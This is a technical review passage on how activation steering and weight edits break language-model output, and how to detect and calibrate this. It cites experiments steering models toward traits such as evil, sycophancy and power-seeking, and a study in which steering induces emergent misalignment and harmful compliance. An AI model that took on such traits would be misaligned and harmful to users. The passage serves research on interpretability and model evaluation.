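Xu and colleagues fitted the curves to Gemma-2-9B, steered at layer 20, and Qwen-2.5-7B, steered at layer 14. They compared seven interventions: two changes to the last matrix of one feed-forward network, two LoRA updates to the same matrix, and three steering vectors. The test questions covered psychopathic personality traits, power-seeking, and ten concepts from AxBench, a collection of steering tasks. Together, these combinations give 42 preference curves and 42 utility curves.

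R² measures how well a formula fits the data compared with a flat line at the data's average. It is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for a formula that fits only as well as the flat line. Of the preference fits, 36 had an R² of at least 0.95, and the lowest was 0.83. All 42 utility fits had an R² of at least 0.96.

These numbers are weaker evidence for the manifold than they appear. The preference formula has nine adjustable constants and the utility formula has eight, enough to fit a smooth curve that rises or falls once and flattens at the ends, whether or not a manifold is involved. A fairer test would compare each formula with one that has as many constants but doesn't assume a manifold, and the paper has no such comparison. The constants also don't come from measurements of the activations. Xu and colleagues infer where the line meets the manifold from the same output curves that the manifold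 is supposed to explain.

Xu and colleagues ran a harder test, fitting the constants on one set of questions and predicting the curve for another. On AxBench, the results differed sharply between interventions. Each cell lists the R² for every training method they tried.

| Intervention | Preference, Gemma | Preference, Qwen | Utility, Gemma | Utility, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight change | −4.25, −1.16 | −12.03, −3.82 | 0.61, 0.73 | −3.07, −1.15 |
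| LoRA update | −0.56, 0.74 | −0.40, −0.13 | 0.96, 0.97 | 0.95, 0.96 |
| Steering vector | 0.75, 0.74, 0.65 | 0.80, 0.71, 0.74 | 0.97, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.97, 0.99, 0.98 |

Refitting the constants on the new questions raised the preference fits for weight changes back to between 0.95 and 0.99. So the formula can match almost any of these curves after the fact, but for weight changes the constants from one set of questions predict little about the next. AxBench has only eight test questions per concept, which may add noise, though the vectors were tested on the same eight. On the other two sets of questions, the weight changes mostly transferred well but clearly failed for power-seeking in Qwen.

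The difference makes sense because only the weight changes move the activation by an amount that depends on the input. A strength that is safe on the prompts used to tune a weight change may therefore not be safe on other prompts. The utility curve for steering vectors did hold up on new questions in 17 of 18 cases. The exception was a difference-of-averages vector on Qwen, with an R² of 0.37.

### Straight lines and curved paths

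If leaving the manifold causes the damage, a path that stays on it should cause less. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) tested this on Llama 3.1 8B in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They used questions whose answers have a natural order, such as days of the week ("What day is four days after Monday?"), months, letters of the alphabet and people's ages.

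Averaging the activations at layer 28 over all questions with the same answer gave one point for each day of the week, and a smooth curve through these points formed a loop. A second curve ran through the model's output probabilities for the same questions. Distances along the first curve correlated with distances along the second at 0.99 for weekdays, 0.89 for months, and 0.999 for both letters and ages. Straight-line distances between the same activations had lower correlations, at 0.89 for weekdays, 0.53 for months, 0.71 for letters, and 0.36 for ages.

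The intervention replaced the model's activation with points on a path from one answer to another, in 50 steps, and let the remaining layers run. One path was a straight line, as in ordinary steering, and the other followed the curve. Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the model's answer moved through Tuesday and Wednesday. Along the straight line, probability jumped between non-adjacent days, and near the middle unrelated tokens sometimes became more likely than any day.

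If the activations for the seven days were evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, for example, the midpoint of the straight line from Tuesday to Friday would be 0.22 from the centre and at least 0.8 from every day. No question about weekdays puts the activation there, so training did not prepare the later layers to process it.

Wurgaft and colleagues scored each path by how far its outputs were, on average, from the nearest point on the curve of natural outputs. They used the Bhattacharyya distance, −log Σ √(p_i q_i), which is zero when the two sets of probabilities, p and q, are identical.

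| Task | Path along the curve | Straight path |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The straight paths scored 2.8 times as high on average. Part of the curve's advantage is built in, because the curve from Monday to Thursday passes through the average activations for Tuesday and Wednesday, where the output is bound to look natural. To avoid this problem, Wurgaft and colleagues ran a second experiment in which they chose a path through natural outputs and had an optimiser search for activations that would produce it, without reference to the activation curve. The activations it found followed that curve much better than a straight line did for weekdays, months and letters (R² of 0.75 to 0.78, against 0.23 to 0.42) and somewhat better for ages (0.47 against 0.24).

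The straight paths also show that the distance travelled can't be what breaks the output in these tasks, though distance from the manifold could be. The output is worst partway along the path. At the end, the furthest point from the start, it is natural again because that point is an average of real activations.

This supports the general idea of Xu and colleagues but not their formula, in which validity can only rise between α = 0 and α₊. If a line starts on a curved manifold, leaves it and meets it again, validity should dip in between. The mismatch is serious unless α₊ is close to zero.

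How far this result applies to ordinary steering is uncertain. A steering vector for sycophancy has no known endpoint, and increasing α only moves the activations further along a straight line. Researchers can use the known order of weekdays to draw the curve, but nobody has established what shape sycophancy or refusal has, if any. Wurgaft and colleagues got similar results for arbitrary words that a model had learned from its prompt to place on a grid. Moving along one axis of the fitted surface barely changed the position on the other. This makes the effect less likely to be specific to calendars, but the experiments covered only the next token, so they don't show whether it holds over a paragraph of text.

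### Equal size, different damage

The sparse-autoencoder experiments of Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen test the role of size more directly, by holding it nearly constant and changing the direction. For each intervention on Qwen3-1.7B, they reported the norm ratio, which is the length of the steered residual stream divided by its unsteered length, and the cosine between the steered and unsteered streams, which is 1 if the direction is unchanged. Suppressing one feature associated with philosophy of mind at α = −1,000 gave a norm ratio of 1.57 and a cosine of 0.64. Suppressing that feature together with two others, for AI self-disclaimers and for wonder, gave 1.50 and 0.64 at α = −500. In both cases the added vector was slightly longer than the unsteered stream.

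Suppressing one feature made the model fill its answers with management talk about automation and "strategic patience", while suppressing all three produced the recipes full of placeholder codes mentioned earlier.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen tested whether any push of that size would do the same. They drew 50 random directions and, for each one, generated eight answers to each of six prompts, or 2,400 answers in all. The table adds two general measures of damage: the share of answers that a simple detector flagged as looping or nearly empty, and the variety of words relative to unsteered text.

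| Intervention | Answers | Norm ratio | Cosine | With placeholder codes | Looping or near-empty | Word variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One feature | 90 | 1.57 | 0.64 | 1 (1.1%) | 4.4% | 0.65 |
| Three features | 72 | 1.50 | 0.64 | 7 (9.7%) | 4.2% | 0.56 |
| Random directions | 2,400 | 1.58 | 0.64 | 6 (0.25%) | 8.5% | 0.65 |

The 95% confidence interval for placeholder codes runs from 4.8% to 18.7% with three features and from 0.1% to 0.5% with random directions, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Three of the six random cases were false alarms, such as "fiscal year (FY)". The difference between three features and one is less certain, because those intervals overlap slightly. The three-feature result is also based on only seven answers, six of which came from the two prompts with the most rigid format, the recipe and the instructions for changing a tyre.

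But the random directions also reduced word variety by a third, as much as suppressing one feature did, and triggered the loop detector about twice as often as either feature condition. From those two measures alone, a reader would conclude that direction made little difference in Qwen. The placeholder count separates the conditions because it measures a failure that Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen had already noticed with the three features.

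A further control gives more convincing evidence about the amount of damage. It used five other sets of three features, each active on everyday prompts and unrelated to the original three, and matched the combined length of each set to the original. None of the 360 answers contained placeholder codes. However, the share of looping or near-empty answers ranged from 8% for two of the sets to 54% for another, even though the interventions were almost identical in size and used the same model and prompts.

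In two other models, amplifying or suppressing features also ruined a larger share of answers to everyday requests than random directions did. In Gemma-2-2B, amplifying three features together ruined 21 of 36 answers, while random directions of matching size ruined 2 of 120. In Llama-3.1-8B, suppressing three features ruined 5 of 24 answers, while random directions ruined none of 120. Word variety fell to 0.30 with the features but only to 0.90 with the random directions, even though the random directions increased the residual stream's norm slightly more (a ratio of 1.74, against 1.69 for the features).

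Interventions of the same size can do different amounts of damage, so size alone does not determine when output breaks down. Damage still generally grew with strength within a single direction, and in Qwen a large enough push did harm whatever its direction. Interventions of the same relative size reduced word variety by about a third in Qwen but by a tenth or less in Llama, so a relative strength that is safe for one model may not be safe for another.

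The control does not settle whether the features merely push the stream further off the manifold, although Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also present it as evidence against that view. The norm ratio and the cosine measure how far the activation has moved from its starting point, and two equally long moves can end at very different distances from the manifold. In the formula of Xu and colleagues, this difference corresponds to a larger or smaller L₊. The formula is consistent with the result but could not have predicted it, because nobody had measured L₊ for these directions beforehand.

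### Amplifying a trait and suppressing it

The sign of α can also move the breaking point. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B towards and away from six traits: evil, sycophancy, hallucination, humour, passion and a defeated attitude they call "loser". They built each vector from answers written under instructions to show the trait and answers written under neutral instructions. GPT-4.1-mini then rated 200 answers per trait from 0 to 100, separately for the trait and for coherence, and they averaged the ratings over five runs.

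Both amplifying and suppressing a trait reduced coherence, but amplifying it did so at lower strengths and more steeply, for all six traits in both models. Izawa and colleagues attribute this difference to how unusual the resulting behaviour is. Subtracting an "evil" vector moves the model towards the neutral answers it was trained to give, and coherence falls only when the subtraction goes too far. Adding the vector moves the model away from those answers from the start.

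If this explanation is right, the sign itself doesn't matter, and suppression should do more damage than amplification when the behaviour is something the model does all the time. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's data only partly support this. They steered single features tied to how each model normally talks about itself. At the largest strengths in the main sweep, suppression reduced word variety more than amplification did in Gemma (0.36 against 0.51) and in Llama (0.86 against about 1.08), as the explanation predicts. In Qwen, amplification was much worse (0.16 against 0.58). When they steered three features at once, the pattern in Gemma reversed for everyday requests. They had also tried to predict which sign would do more damage from how often the model already showed the behaviour, and were right for one model out of three. Finding that a strength is safe in one direction is therefore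 weak evidence that it is safe in the other.

The loss of coherence barely showed up in the tests that steering studies often rely on. For every trait except hallucination, scores on the MMLU knowledge test stayed within half a percent of the unsteered model's, even at strengths that made the written answers incoherent. One probable reason is that Izawa and colleagues steered only the response tokens. The model can then read a multiple-choice question undisturbed and has to get very little output right, whereas in a long answer each damaged token becomes context for the next. Taimeskhanov and colleagues did see MMLU scores fall under strong steering, so the test can detect some damage.

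Perplexity was little better at tracking coherence. Izawa and colleagues measured the perplexity of the steered answers under the unsteered model. In Qwen, it rose about equally in both steering directions, although coherence fell more in one direction than the other. In Llama, perplexity roughly followed coherence. Scores on IFEval, which checks whether a model obeys explicit instructions, declined only at strengths above those at which coherence had already collapsed.

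### Steering three attention heads

Izawa and colleagues suspected that adding the vector to the residual stream causes the damage, because the stream carries information about everything the model is processing. An average difference taken there will include much that is unrelated to the trait, so they looked for the place where the trait enters the stream.

Each attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel, and its output is a sum, Σ o_i W_i, where o_i is the output of head i and W_i is the matrix that carries it into the stream. For each head they computed f(o_i), the average output when the model shows the trait minus the average when it doesn't, and scored the head by

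s_i = (f(o_i) W_i) · f(A)

where A is the output of the whole attention layer. A head scores highly if it contributes a lot in the direction in which the layer as a whole shifts. Three heads in layer 20 of Qwen and three in layer 14 of Llama came out on top for all six traits. When Izawa and colleagues switched off the high-scoring heads in Qwen while the instructions asked for a trait, the trait scores dropped sharply and coherence did not. Switching off random heads had no such effect on the traits.

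They then compared steering only these heads with steering the residual stream and the full attention output. Comparing the sites at equal α would mean little, so they varied the strength at each site and averaged the trait scores attainable at every level of coherence from 80 upwards. For humour in Qwen, this average was 17.8 when they added the vector to the stream at the end of the layer, 29.6 when they added it to the stream right after attention, and 60.7 when they steered the three heads. They tested both amplifying and suppressing six traits, and steering the heads gave the best result in 11 of the 12 cases in Qwen and 9 of 12 in Llama. The exceptions in Llama were amplifying evil, sycophancy and hallucination, where steering the stream after attention worked best. The gap was large for hallucination, at 56.3 against 38.5.

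The result is useful, but the location is probably not what explains it. If a program adds αf(o_i) to the output of each selected head, the attention layer's output changes by

α Σ f(o_i) W_i

with the sum over the selected heads. This is a fixed vector, and in these two models it goes straight into the residual stream. Steering three heads is therefore the same operation as adding one particular vector to the stream after attention. What differs from ordinary steering is the direction of that vector, which leaves out whatever the other heads and the earlier layers contributed to the average difference. The experiment is best read as further evidence that some directions produce the same trait at a lower cost in coherence, along with a practical way to find one.

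Izawa and colleagues tried steering additional heads that counteract the trait, because they thought these might keep the text coherent, but this did not help. For humour in Qwen, the result fell from 60.7 to 41.1. The heads were harder to isolate in two larger models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, where several layers contained heads of this kind.

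## How to detect that an intervention has broken the model

No single measurement detects every way an intervention can break a model. The checks that take the least compute need only the model's next-token probabilities on prepared text, so they can rule out many intervention strengths before the model generates any answers. The next checks need generated answers, later ones also need a second model to rate those answers, and the last need a person to read them. The table lists the checks in the order to run them.

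| Check | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on human text | Broad loss of the ability to predict language | Loops that form only when the model writes; damage to a few prompts |
| KL divergence from the unmodified model | Any change in predictions on the test text | Whether the change does harm |
| Prompt-swap test | Context loss | Wrong answers and nonsense that still vary with the prompt |
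| Repeated n-grams, n-gram entropy | Loops | Random words, near-empty answers |
| Coherence score | Unreadable or irrelevant answers | Identical answers to similar prompts; whatever the judge gets wrong |
| Capability benchmarks | Collapse | Damage that builds up over a long answer |
| Reading samples | Failures that nobody thought to measure | Rare failures |

### Perplexity on fixed human text

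The usual first check is to compare the perplexity of the modified and original models on human-written text. The best evidence for this check comes from weight editing. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) found in *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* that rewriting a single fact can ruin a model, and they wanted to detect such cases without running benchmarks after every edit.

The researchers edited GPT-2-XL, GPT-J and Llama2-7b to produce versions of each model at 23 levels of perplexity, measured on 1,000 English sentences from books, Wikipedia and web pages. They spaced twenty levels as evenly as they could between the original model's perplexity and 1,000, and aimed for 5,000, 10,000 and 50,000 with the other three. They allowed any editing method. For example, one ROME edit raised Llama2-7b's perplexity to 9,613, while 18 successive edits by fine-tuning raised it to 97.

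Yang and colleagues then tested every version on PIQA (physical common sense), HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) and LAMBADA (predicting a passage's last word). They also tested Llama2-7b on part of MMLU and on two question-answering tests, Natural Questions and SQuAD 2.0. They used Spearman's rank correlation to compare the versions' perplexity with their test scores. Higher perplexity went with lower scores, and the correlation was statistically significant for every task (p < 0.01). It was weaker for the two question-answering tests, where scores dropped to the level of guessing early on.

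They also compared perplexity with the measures that editing studies had relied on. Locality checks whether the model's answers to unrelated questions stay the same, and 1 is a perfect score. N-gram entropy is low when a text keeps repeating the same short phrases. Two single edits to GPT-2-XL gave these results:

| Edit | Perplexity | PIQA | Locality | N-gram entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maker of the product Motion: Apple → Microsoft | 6,274.74 | 54.6% | 1 | 612 |
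| Location of Vanderbilt University: Nashville → Toronto | 68.38 | 70.8% | 0 | 643 |

The unedited model has a perplexity of 68.39 and scores 70.8% on PIQA, where guessing would score 50%. The first edit therefore destroyed most of the model's ability, yet it got a perfect locality score and lowered n-gram entropy by only 5%. The second edit did no visible harm but got the worst possible locality score. Two edits are too few to estimate how often these measures are wrong, but they show that a collapsed model can score well on both.

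The validation supports using perplexity to detect collapse, but it is much weaker evidence that perplexity detects mild damage. Llama2-7b starts at a perplexity of 37, and the perplexity levels tested below 1,000 are about 50 apart. The first level above the original is therefore more than double its perplexity, which is a cross-entropy increase of over 0.8. The experiment doesn't test whether an increase of 0.1 predicts anything about test scores.

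Yang and colleagues treat a perplexity above 1,000 as collapse. That is 27 times the original value for Llama2-7b but only 15 times for GPT-2-XL, so a limit relative to the original model would be more consistent. The threshold also misses serious damage. After 107 ordinary edits with MEMIT, a method that extends ROME to several layers, Llama2-7b had a perplexity of about 100. It still scored 71% on PIQA, down from 78%, but its score on Natural Questions had fallen from 18.6% to 1.2%.

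The check can take very little compute. Yang and colleagues screened tens of thousands of edits with only 50 sentences, after finding that the number of sentences hardly affected the correlation with test scores. A rank-one edit may affect few prompts beyond those about the edited subject, so the check should also include sentences about that subject.

### Why the modified model's own text is a poor test

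Perplexity measured on the modified model's own answers is a poor test for repetition, because a loop is easy to predict once it has started and so lowers the perplexity. Suppose that −log p averages 3 over the first 10 tokens of a 200-token answer and 0.1 over the other 190, which repeat those 10. The overall average is 0.245, so the perplexity is about 1.3, compared with about 20 for the first 10 tokens alone.

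Measuring the answers' perplexity with the unmodified model avoids the modified model's bias towards words that the intervention favours, but it can still miss loops, because they are easy for the unmodified model to predict too. *Perturbation, Not Provenance* (2026), a study of steering as a way to watermark text, reports an example with Qwen3-1.7B. Strong steering towards formality produced answers that repeated "singular" and "singularly" over and over, yet their perplexity was only 1.15 times that of unsteered text when measured with Qwen, and 1.13 times when measured with an independent model, Llama-3.1-8B. At lower strengths the ratio was below 1, which would suggest that steering had improved the text.

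*Correlation Dimension of Auto-Regressive Large Language Models* (2025) used Falcon3-10B to score normal and degenerate answers to twenty generic questions. Perplexity was much lower than normal for repetitive answers and higher than normal for incoherent ones, so an intervention that causes both problems could leave the average perplexity unchanged. The paper proposes correlation dimension, a measure from fractal geometry of a text's self-similarity as processed by a language model. This fell for repetitive, incoherent and bland answers alike, though twenty questions is a small test.

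Measuring perplexity on fixed human text avoids both distortions because the intervention can't change the text being scored. But the model generates no text in this test, so loops can't form, as with the prewritten answers used to measure utility. Low perplexity on human text justifies moving on to the next check, but it isn't enough to show that a strength is safe.

### KL divergence from the unmodified model

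KL divergence, measured on the same text, detects changes that don't affect perplexity. Suppose the word that actually comes next has a probability of 50%, and an intervention changes the probabilities of two other words from 30% and 20% to 20% and 30%. Perplexity stays the same, but the KL divergence is about 0.04. Yang and colleagues mention that Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues proposed using KL divergence on edited models in 2023, because locality measures only the answers to particular prompts and leaves out the rest of the probability distribution.

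*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compares steering directions at strengths that cause the same average divergence on neutral sentences, and it sets that level of divergence separately for each model and concept. According to the paper, two directions with equal divergence on neutral text may still disrupt a particular task by different amounts. The test text should therefore include prompts like those the model will receive in use. A limit on divergence also needs calibrating against one of the later checks.

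### A prompt-swap test for context loss

Neither perplexity nor KL divergence directly measures whether the model still uses the prompt. Taimeskhanov and colleagues name prompt-independent output as a sign that steering has gone too far, but don't give a way to measure it. The test described here is a deduction from their theory, and it has no validated threshold. It gives the modified model N unrelated prompts and measures how much its next-token predictions differ between them:

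S(α) = (1/N) Σ KL(p_i ‖ p̄)

Here p_i is the set of next-token probabilities after prompt i, p̄ is the average of all N sets, and the sum runs over the prompts. S is the average information that one sampled token provides about which prompt the model received. It is zero if every prompt leads to the same predictions, and it can't exceed log N. Dividing S(α) by S(0), the value for the unmodified model, gives the share of the original dependence on the prompt that remains. This share must fall to zero as the probabilities approach the limit that Taimeskhanov and colleagues derived for large α, which is the same for every prompt.

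The earlier three-token example shows how the measure behaves. The two prompts ask for the capitals of France and Italy, and the steering vector points towards "joy". The last column gives the KL divergence from the unmodified model for the question about France.

| α | S(α) | Share of S(0) | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.63 | 100% | 0 |
| 1 | 0.57 | 90% | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 48% | 0.48 |
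| 10 | 0.037 | 6% | 1.72 |
| 30 | 0.004 | 0.7% | 2.27 |

In this example both measures would detect the failure. They disagree for a weight edit that makes the model answer "Rome" for France and "Paris" for Italy, with the original probabilities swapped. The KL divergence is then 5.3, more than steering causes at any strength, but S stays at 0.63 because the answers, though wrong, depend on the question as much as before.

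When testing a real model, every prompt should end with the same words, such as "The answer is". Otherwise a model that responded only to the last token would pass the test, because its predictions would still differ between prompts. The unmodified model's predictions should also differ clearly between the prompts. Chat models tend to open many answers the same way, which makes S(0) small and the ratio unreliable.

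A model can also start ignoring the prompt partway through an answer, once it gets stuck in a loop. One test is to have the modified model answer one prompt, place that answer after each of the other prompts, and compute S at later positions. S must also be computed for the unmodified model on the same texts, because any model depends less on the prompt when it has a long answer to continue.

Some interventions lower S by design, such as a vector meant to make the model refuse every request. A rank-one edit can also break the model while leaving S above zero. In the limit derived earlier, such an edit allows only two sets of predictions, so S can't exceed log 2, or about 0.69, however many prompts the test uses.

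### Counting repeated phrases

Detecting loops requires text that the model has generated. The simplest repetition rate is the share of an answer's n-grams (runs of n consecutive words or tokens) that appeared earlier in the answer. For example, an answer that consists of one sentence of ten different words written five times has 47 four-word runs. Only 10 of them are distinct, so the other 37 are repeats and the rate is 79%.

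In *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*, a filter keeps an answer only if its repetition rate is below 0.25 for single tokens, 0.3 for pairs and 0.2 for runs of four, and a measure of its n-gram diversity is above 0.5. Other projects should check these limits on unmodified output before using them, because repetition rates can be computed in several ways and longer texts repeat more of their words even when nothing is wrong. In *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026) truncated answers to reduce this length effect before comparing their diversity.

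N-gram entropy summarises the same counts in one number, −Σ f log₂ f, where f is the share of the text that each distinct n-gram makes up. A text with 100 word pairs that all differ has an entropy of 6.6 bits, while a text that only repeats four pairs in a loop has an entropy of 2 bits. But 100 different pairs of random words also have an entropy of 6.6 bits, so a model that has collapsed into producing random words can still have normal entropy.

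Repetition checks also miss near-empty answers, which are too short to repeat anything. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen report a case in which all three rules of their detector missed repeated words because there were separators between them. The text was also highly predictable to the unsteered model, so its perplexity was low and didn't reveal the problem. Removing punctuation before counting repeats would catch some of these cases, and requiring a minimum length would catch the near-empty answers.

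Counting repetition within single answers misses a model that gives the same fluent answer to every prompt. Deshpande and colleagues measure diversity across the whole set of answers, which can reveal this problem. One of their measures is the compression ratio, which is higher when the answers share more text, because shared text compresses into less space. They steered two OLMo-2 models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and found that stronger steering consistently made the answers less diverse. This loss of diversity is a useful warning, though answers can also become more alike simply because they all express the intended trait.

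### Coherence scores and the models that assign them

A coherence score detects irrelevant answers and random words as well as repetitive text. A second language model usually assigns the score. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (Cao, Lou and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-4o-mini to rate answers from 0 to 100. A score of 0 means incoherent or invalid text, 50 means a partly coherent but confused answer, and 100 means an answer that fits the question and contains no obvious confusion. Answers that score above 50 count as coherent. The score doesn't measure safety or factual accuracy, so a clear refusal and a fluent harmful answer can both score high.

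*Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) reviews studies in which judge models favoured answers because of their length or their position in a comparison. It also cites a study in which only the largest models agreed reasonably well with human exam graders, and even these tended to mark leniently and were sensitive to the complexity of their instructions. Lenient marking makes the usable range of intervention strengths look wider than it is.

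Agreement between judges is some reassurance that their scores are reliable. Taimeskhanov and colleagues compared four models as judges of whether a concept was present in steered text. The three trained to follow instructions gave similar curves, but Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a small model without that training, was unreliable. In a small trial, Deshpande and colleagues found correlations of 0.72 to 0.88 between the scores of Anthropic's Haiku and Opus. Both comparisons covered the intended trait, not coherence, and related models may make the same mistakes.

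A judge that scores steered text can be tested on texts whose quality is already known, such as answers from the unmodified model, the same answers with their words shuffled, a sentence repeated twenty times, and a good answer to a different question. If it doesn't score the unmodified model's answers clearly higher than the rest, its scores for steered text are unreliable.

Deshpande and colleagues measure coherence with ArmoRM instead of a general judge. ArmoRM is a reward model (a network trained to score answers) that has a separate score for coherence. A reward model with only one overall score would give a lower score to a fluent answer that was toxic or unfaithful to its source, so successful steering towards those traits would look like damage.

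A missing rating can also be a sign that an intervention has broken the model. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026) rated steered text from Llama 3.2 3B on a scale of 1 to 5, and kept only configurations with an average above 2.5. For some of the strongest interventions, the judge declined to rate any of the text, which the paper interprets as a symptom of extreme degeneration. Averaging only the available scores would leave out the worst outputs and overstate quality. An answer without a rating should count as a failure until someone has looked at it.

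### When broken text looks like the absence of a trait

Garbled answers get low trait scores, which can greatly affect an experiment's results. Cao and colleagues measured coherence alongside the trait in Qwen3.5-27B. They added steering vectors at the first 16 layers and gave the model 313 harmful requests at each strength. Their trait score is the share of all 313 answers that are both harmful and coherent, so it can't exceed the share that are coherent.

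| Strength | Coherent answers | Average coherence | Highest possible trait score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 313 of 313 | 94 | 100% |
| 3 | 63 of 313 | 26 | 20% |
| 5 | 4 of 313 | 4 | 1.3% |

At strength 5, the trait score would be close to zero regardless of how the vector had affected the model's willingness to cause harm. One answer at strength 3 began with the same formatting tag four times, and the answer to the same request at strength 5 began with a line-break tag and end-of-text markers. Neither answer is a refusal, so Cao and colleagues warn against interpreting the low scores at high strengths as a return to safe behaviour.

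Computing the trait score over coherent answers alone removes the ceiling but leaves a small and possibly unrepresentative sample. If none of four coherent answers showed the trait, its true frequency among such answers could still be as high as 53%, the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval. The prompts that still get coherent answers may also differ from the rest, for instance by being easier to answer. A paper should therefore report how many answers were coherent at each strength and how many of those showed the trait.

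The opposite error is to count nonsense as success, as the permissive judge in Taimeskhanov and colleagues' experiments could. Under their stricter instruction for the concept "evil", the judge should give a 1 only if malicious harm or cruelty is the dominant meaning, and a 0 if the text is gibberish. This prevents some false positives, but a 0 can then mean either a harmless answer or a broken one, and distinguishing them requires a separate coherence score.

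### Capability benchmarks and the length of the answer

Benchmarks measure whether the model can still do useful work. They are good at confirming collapse, but often show little change at the moderate strengths people choose in practice. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé applied five steering methods to four models with up to 8 billion parameters, choosing the strength on a separate set of prompts. They then ran MMLU and GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, and measured fluency with a perplexity-based score. They found no statistically significant loss of general ability in 19 of the 20 combinations of method and model.

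The exception was a vector trained directly to make compliant answers more likely, applied to Qwen-2.5-7B. MMLU accuracy fell from 62% to 33%, not far above guessing, GSM8K accuracy fell from 19% to 2%, and the fluency score fell from −3.8 to −16. The same method caused no comparable loss in the other three models, so a benchmark result for one model is weak evidence about another.

Each test used 500 questions, which gives a margin of error of about 4 percentage points when accuracy is near 50%, so small losses could have gone unnoticed. A benchmark also can't detect damage if the unmodified model already fails it. Gemma-2-2B scored 0% on GSM8K before steering, mostly because it didn't put its answers in the required format. When Goyal and Daumé marked the answers more leniently, the steered and unsteered versions performed about equally well.

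Tests that require only a short answer can miss a broken model. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) measures the effect of steering by the logit of a desired answer minus the logit of its opposite, and takes the slope of this difference against strength. Suppose the logits are 3 for the desired answer, 1 for its opposite and 12 for an unrelated word. The difference of 2 looks healthy, but the model would produce the desired answer only about once in 8,000 attempts. Adding up the probability of all acceptable answers would detect this failure, but not one that begins after the first few words.

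The longer an answer is, the more chances a small error has to cause a breakdown. If each token has a 0.5% chance of starting an irreversible breakdown, 95% of answers survive 10 tokens, 53% survive 128 and 28% survive 256. The real risk won't be constant, but this is why a model can pass a multiple-choice test and still fail to write an essay. Deshpande and colleagues generated 256 tokens to catch later failures, and report that most earlier steering studies stopped before 128. Even 256 tokens is too short a test for a model that will write 1,000-token answers.

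Izawa and colleagues chose coherence as their main measure of quality because their steered models kept their MMLU scores even as the written answers became incoherent. Unlike MMLU, IFEval requires written answers, but an answer in the right format can pass and still make little sense.

### Reading the output

Automatic checks can only find the failures they were built for, so someone has to read a sample of answers before relying on the scores. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) steered a model towards obeying its system prompt (the deployer's standing instructions) when the user contradicted it. In a test with a rule about verb tense, strong steering made the automatic checker's result misleading, and the answer drifted into phrases like "you have long since stopped" without ever addressing the question. Another output met the formal requirement, but its content got worse. After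 seeing such examples, the researchers adopted a stricter measure of compliance and inspected the highest-scoring configurations by hand.

High-scoring answers are worth reading by hand because a search for the best strength selects whatever the scoring program rates highly, including answers it scored wrongly. They are a biased sample, so the reader also needs answers drawn at random. It helps to mix in answers from the unmodified model and hide the strengths, since a person who expects damage at α = 10 is more likely to find it. The prompts should include some that require a rigid format, such as the recipe request that exposed placeholder codes in Qwen3-1.7B.

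Detecting rarer failures requires reading more answers. If 5% of answers are broken, a random sample of 30 has a 79% chance of including at least one broken answer, and a sample of 60 has a 95% chance. If a failure affects one answer in 1,000, a 95% chance of finding it requires a sample of about 3,000. At that scale, it is more practical to run the automatic checks on every answer, then read the flagged answers and a random sample of the rest.

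## How to set the strength of a steering vector

No formula gives the right strength for a new steering vector, so researchers have to search for it. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest first finding α*, the largest strength before the model clearly degenerates. A model has degenerated when a few tokens get nearly all the probability or the output stops depending on the prompt. They suggest then searching between 0 and α* for the strength at which the target concept appears most often while a measure of damage, such as the increase in cross-entropy, stays below a limit.

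The rule doesn't say what the limit should be, yet the limit largely decides the result. The concept usually appears more often as α rises, so the search tends to end where the damage reaches the limit. The rule also takes the vector, the layer and the test prompts as given. A full procedure has six steps:

1. Choose candidate layers and the token positions to steer.
2. Scale the vector to a known length.
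3. Generate answers at a range of positive and negative strengths, with the decoding settings fixed.
4. Find α*, where the output clearly degenerates.
5. Between 0 and α*, take the strongest effect that stays within the quality limit.
6. Measure the effect and the quality again at that strength, on new prompts.

### Choosing the layer

Steering usually works best somewhere in the middle of the network, but the best layer varies. In *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*, Hao, Panda and colleagues (2025) steered two Llama 3 models one layer at a time with α = ±1. Layer 15 of 32 worked best in the 8B model and layer 29 of 80 in the 70B model. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) found that similar layers worked best in Llama-3.3-70B, 26 for honesty and 29 for compassion. When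 they steered for compassion, large additions beyond layer 30 badly damaged coherence.

Later layers can still be better for some tasks. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (Morise, 2026) tested steering a model to ask one of seven kinds of question about a topic, such as questions about causes or alternatives. In Gemma-2-9B, which has 42 layers, steering worked better at layer 31 than at layer 20 for six of the seven kinds.

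Comparing layers at a single α can lead to the wrong choice, because the same α may be mild at one layer and excessive at another. Herbster and colleagues instead choose the layer, strength and token positions together. This takes many more runs (five strengths at each of 80 layers make 400 settings), so it makes sense to try every fourth layer first.

### Steering the prompt or only the answer

Adding a steering vector at every position also changes the activations of the prompt's tokens. Later layers compute the prompt's keys and values from those activations, so the model generates its answer from a distorted representation of the prompt. Adding the vector only at generated tokens leaves the prompt's keys and values intact, so each new token can still attend to the original prompt.

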